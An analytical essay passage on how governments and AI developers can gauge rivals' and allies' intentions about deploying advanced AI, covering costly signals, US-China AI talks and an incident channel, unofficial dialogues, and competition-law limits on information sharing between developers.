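Suppose State X warns that it will match the cyber model if State A fields it. A thinks X is equally likely to mean this or to be bluffing. X would issue the warning either way because it wants A to hold back, so A should still put the chance that X means it at 50%.

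X can prove more by doing something that a bluffer would not find worthwhile. Suppose X gains 5 if A holds back. Building a large data centre costs X only 1 if it means to match the model, because it would need the computing power anyway, but 6 if it is bluffing. Only a sincere X gains by building, so the data centre is a costly signal. The signal depends on the difference between the two costs, so a data centre that X wanted for other purposes would prove nothing, however expensive it was. Real signals are less clear-cut. If sincere states build 80% of the time and bluffers 20%, construction raises A's estimate that X is sincere from 50% to 80%.

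In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished costs a state bears whatever happens next, such as the price of a data centre, from costs it bears only if it backs down, such as embarrassment at breaking a public promise. A private assurance in a meeting usually involves neither kind of cost.

A rival's warning can be true even if the rival would have said the same thing when bluffing. In October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Most American officials dismissed this as a bluff, partly because they distrusted the ambassador, and China intervened within weeks. The officials had reason to give the warning little weight, since China would have sent it either way, but they had no reason to treat it as a sign that China would stay out.

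A threat from November 2026 is just as hard to interpret. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a new American rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead. But an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought China should hold off on its strongest countermeasure, new controls on rare earths, because it would wreck the trade truce. China had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later that month. Letting the ban return would have been much better evidence of resolve than the warning, because it would have cost Chinese exporters sales and put the truce at risk.

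### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China to follow. The agreement disproved any assumption that China would refuse to make such a statement. It is weaker evidence of what China will do, because it included no inspections, so a government planning to automate its launches could also have agreed to it.

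Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Officials held the first round in September as part of trade talks. Later that month, the Chinese state news report *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) announced that the two countries would also set up a channel for AI incidents and meet again in November. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had held technical-level talks and heard each other's perspectives, but that there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

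The two governments' accounts of these contacts don't always match. After the September summit, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like calling AI "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The accounts differed again in November, this time on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the presidents had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

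An analyst who relied on Bessent would therefore be forecasting Chinese behaviour from an American's description of a Chinese promise. Starting from what both governments say is safer, though their statements here are very general. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The incident channel could provide more useful evidence. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players' response depended on whether they blamed China or a runaway AI, so a quick message about the cause of an attack could change what a government does. But a state that had attacked on purpose would also blame a runaway AI, so the victim has little reason to believe a denial unless it comes with technical records that the victim can check. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is more believable, because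 a deliberate attacker would give up surprise by sending one.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which incidents are bad enough to pass on. He suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, though its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not given a starting date or specified which incidents would count. Even a working channel is useful only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American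 counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

None of this involves asking a rival how it would respond to a particular deployment. Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help each government judge how careful the other's developers are. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. He may be right, but chips are the AI-related subject on which the two governments have most often had to guess each other's next move.

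### Unofficial talks

People outside government can discuss questions that officials avoid. On 12 November 2026, American political, strategic and business figures met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that this dialogue has taken place 15 times, and that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more cooperation on AI when he met the American participants. The published accounts consist mostly of diplomatic courtesies, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone learned anything.

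The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Their agreement shows that some leading Chinese scientists share this worry with Western scientists, but it does not bind the Chinese government. Chinese participants also take a risk if they contradict official policy.

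Such meetings are best suited to questions that forecasting tournaments cannot score, such as whether an adversary will see the cyber model as defensive. An American could ask a retired Chinese officer how people in Beijing would view American banks getting a model that repairs their software. The answer would at least come from someone who has worked in that system, and most wargames have no such player.

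Contact between rivals has sometimes corrected an assumption. At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Soviet missile defences would force the United States to build more missiles. Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and offence was not. His answer showed that American strategists who expected any sensible leader to share their view of missile defence had been mirror-imaging. But it would have been a poor forecast of later Soviet policy, because in 1972, after long negotiations, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

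Many American officials assumed that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign monitoring near its nuclear test sites. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American scientists were installing earthquake sensors near the main site in Kazakhstan. Granting this access was stronger evidence than a verbal assurance, because a government that wanted to cheat would have had much more to lose by it.

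The known cases in AI are much smaller. The student in Munich who had reproduced GPT-2 dropped his plan to publish it after talking to other researchers, but he had no government or shareholders to answer to.

### Reading what the other side writes

Analysts can also study what a rival's officials and officers write for each other. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller compared the warnings China issued before and during past disputes, including those in which it went to war. They found that official statements tended to become more severe in recognisable steps, from routine protests to explicit warnings by senior bodies. Analysts can watch for these steps, but the cases are few and none is about AI. To judge how seriously to take a phrase such as "countermeasures", researchers could list every time China's commerce ministry has used it and count how often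 action followed.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). In them, Chinese defence experts complained about poor data, weak testing and AI systems that commanders could not trust. An American planner who assumes that China would rush to copy a battlefield AI system should take these doubts seriously. The complaints are somewhat more believable because they contradict the usual propaganda about Chinese strength, but researchers who want bigger budgets have a good reason to describe their country as behind.

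Censorship makes silence hard to interpret. If no Chinese journal discusses sabotaging American data centres, the idea may be unpopular, censors may have removed it, or the discussion may be secret. Some writing is also meant for foreigners, such as Soviet claims that the USSR was only reacting to American weapons. Access is getting worse too, and China's largest academic database restricted foreign users in 2023.

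A rival's purchases are often better evidence than its writings. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown, identifies 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. The contracts show what the military was willing to pay for, although secret purchases are missing. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because China was building its own. Giving up good chips during a shortage is a sacrifice, so this supports the assumption that China wants to stop depending on American suppliers. It doesn't show whether the companies or regulators made that choice.

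### Consulting allies

A government can tell an ally about a capability in confidence and let the ally test it. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The tests measured what the models could do, and through them some British officials learned about the capabilities early. Officials who have this knowledge can say how their government would react to a specific model.

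Governments don't always find out what allies think before announcing a policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into groups according to how many advanced AI chips they could buy. Ten members of the European Union were in the most favoured group, while the other 17, including Poland, faced limits. The European Commission objected on the same day. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump's officials had other reasons to dislike a Biden rule, so the objections may not have been decisive. But the Commission's reaction was easy to foresee, and the Biden administration could have asked the Polish government privately at almost no risk.

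Allies that depend on the deploying state may not answer honestly. The November 2026 chip rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Thailand, an American treaty ally, may keep quiet because it needs American chips. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Thailand dislikes the rule, and that it would stay silent 80% of the time if it did and always if it did not. Its silence then lowers that chance only to 44%.

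An ally may also exaggerate. A government that wants access to the cyber model has an incentive to say it will otherwise turn to a Chinese supplier. To check this, a developer or government can ask whether the ally has tested the supplier's model or drafted a contract. It can also ask several of the ally's ministries separately, because a finance ministry worried about the country's banks may answer differently from a foreign ministry that wants to avoid a quarrel.

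### What competitors may discuss

Developer A could ask Developer B when its next model will be ready, but competition law makes this dangerous. American and European law both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and in Europe even exchanging sensitive plans can count as an offence. The details of each case matter, but the risks look roughly like this:

| What A might ask B | Legal risk | Reason |
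|---|---|---|
| How do you test for cyberattack skill? | Low | Better tests seldom reduce competition |
| Have you seen attackers use this technique? | Low | US agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem |
| When will you launch, and at what price? | High | The answer would help the companies to coordinate |
| Will you hold your model back if we hold back ours? | High | Customers would lose a product because of a private deal |

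The questions in the last two rows would do most to test A's assumptions. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which covers the safer topics.

Competitors that agree to limit competition can break the law even when their purpose is good. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers that agreed to delay models for safety would be trying to reduce harm, whereas the carmakers' deal allowed more pollution, but regulators would still see competitors limiting what they sell. Regulators can also act against public statements. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of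 newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had proposed an end to a price war with its only rival on a call with investors. The public replies to Amodei's call to slow down were much vaguer than that proposal.

Developers have some lawful options. They can ask the US Justice Department for its view of a planned arrangement, or ask Congress for an exemption. They could also give their forecasts to an independent body that publishes only a combined result, such as the number of companies that expect to reach a capability within six months. US guidance for hospitals once treated such surveys as safe if they had at least five participants and used data more than three months old, but the government withdrew it in 2023. AI developers would have struggled to meet that standard anyway, because there are only a few leading companies. And if rivals took four months to match a capability,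 a three-month-old forecast could miss most of that period.

Developer A can also read the disclosures B must make to investors. These are probably more reliable than boasts on B's blog, because investors can sue over a false statement in a share-offering document.

### When the question gives away the secret

Asking a rival about a capability can reveal that it exists, and the reaction the rival shows can be a poor basis for a forecast. At Potsdam in July 1945, Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed so little interest that some of the Americans thought he had not understood. He already knew about the atomic bomb project from his spies, and Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled in his memoirs that Stalin talked that evening about speeding up the Soviet project.

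In the worked example, learning exactly how likely the rival is to launch first raises the developer's average payoff from −2 to −1.5. But suppose that asking might alert the rival, which would then launch regardless of what the developer did. The developer's best reply would be to launch as well, for a payoff of −4. Even if the rival always answers truthfully, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of alerting it is below 20%. If its answer is cheap talk, asking carries this risk and has no benefit.

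A developer can reduce the risk by asking about a type of capability that everyone already expects, or by including the real question among several others. It can ask allies first, though anyone it tells might leak the secret. The risk is also lower just before a restricted release. If 40 software companies will receive the cyber model on Monday, Developer A reveals little by asking allied governments about it on Friday, and it can still delay the release if their answers are worse than expected.
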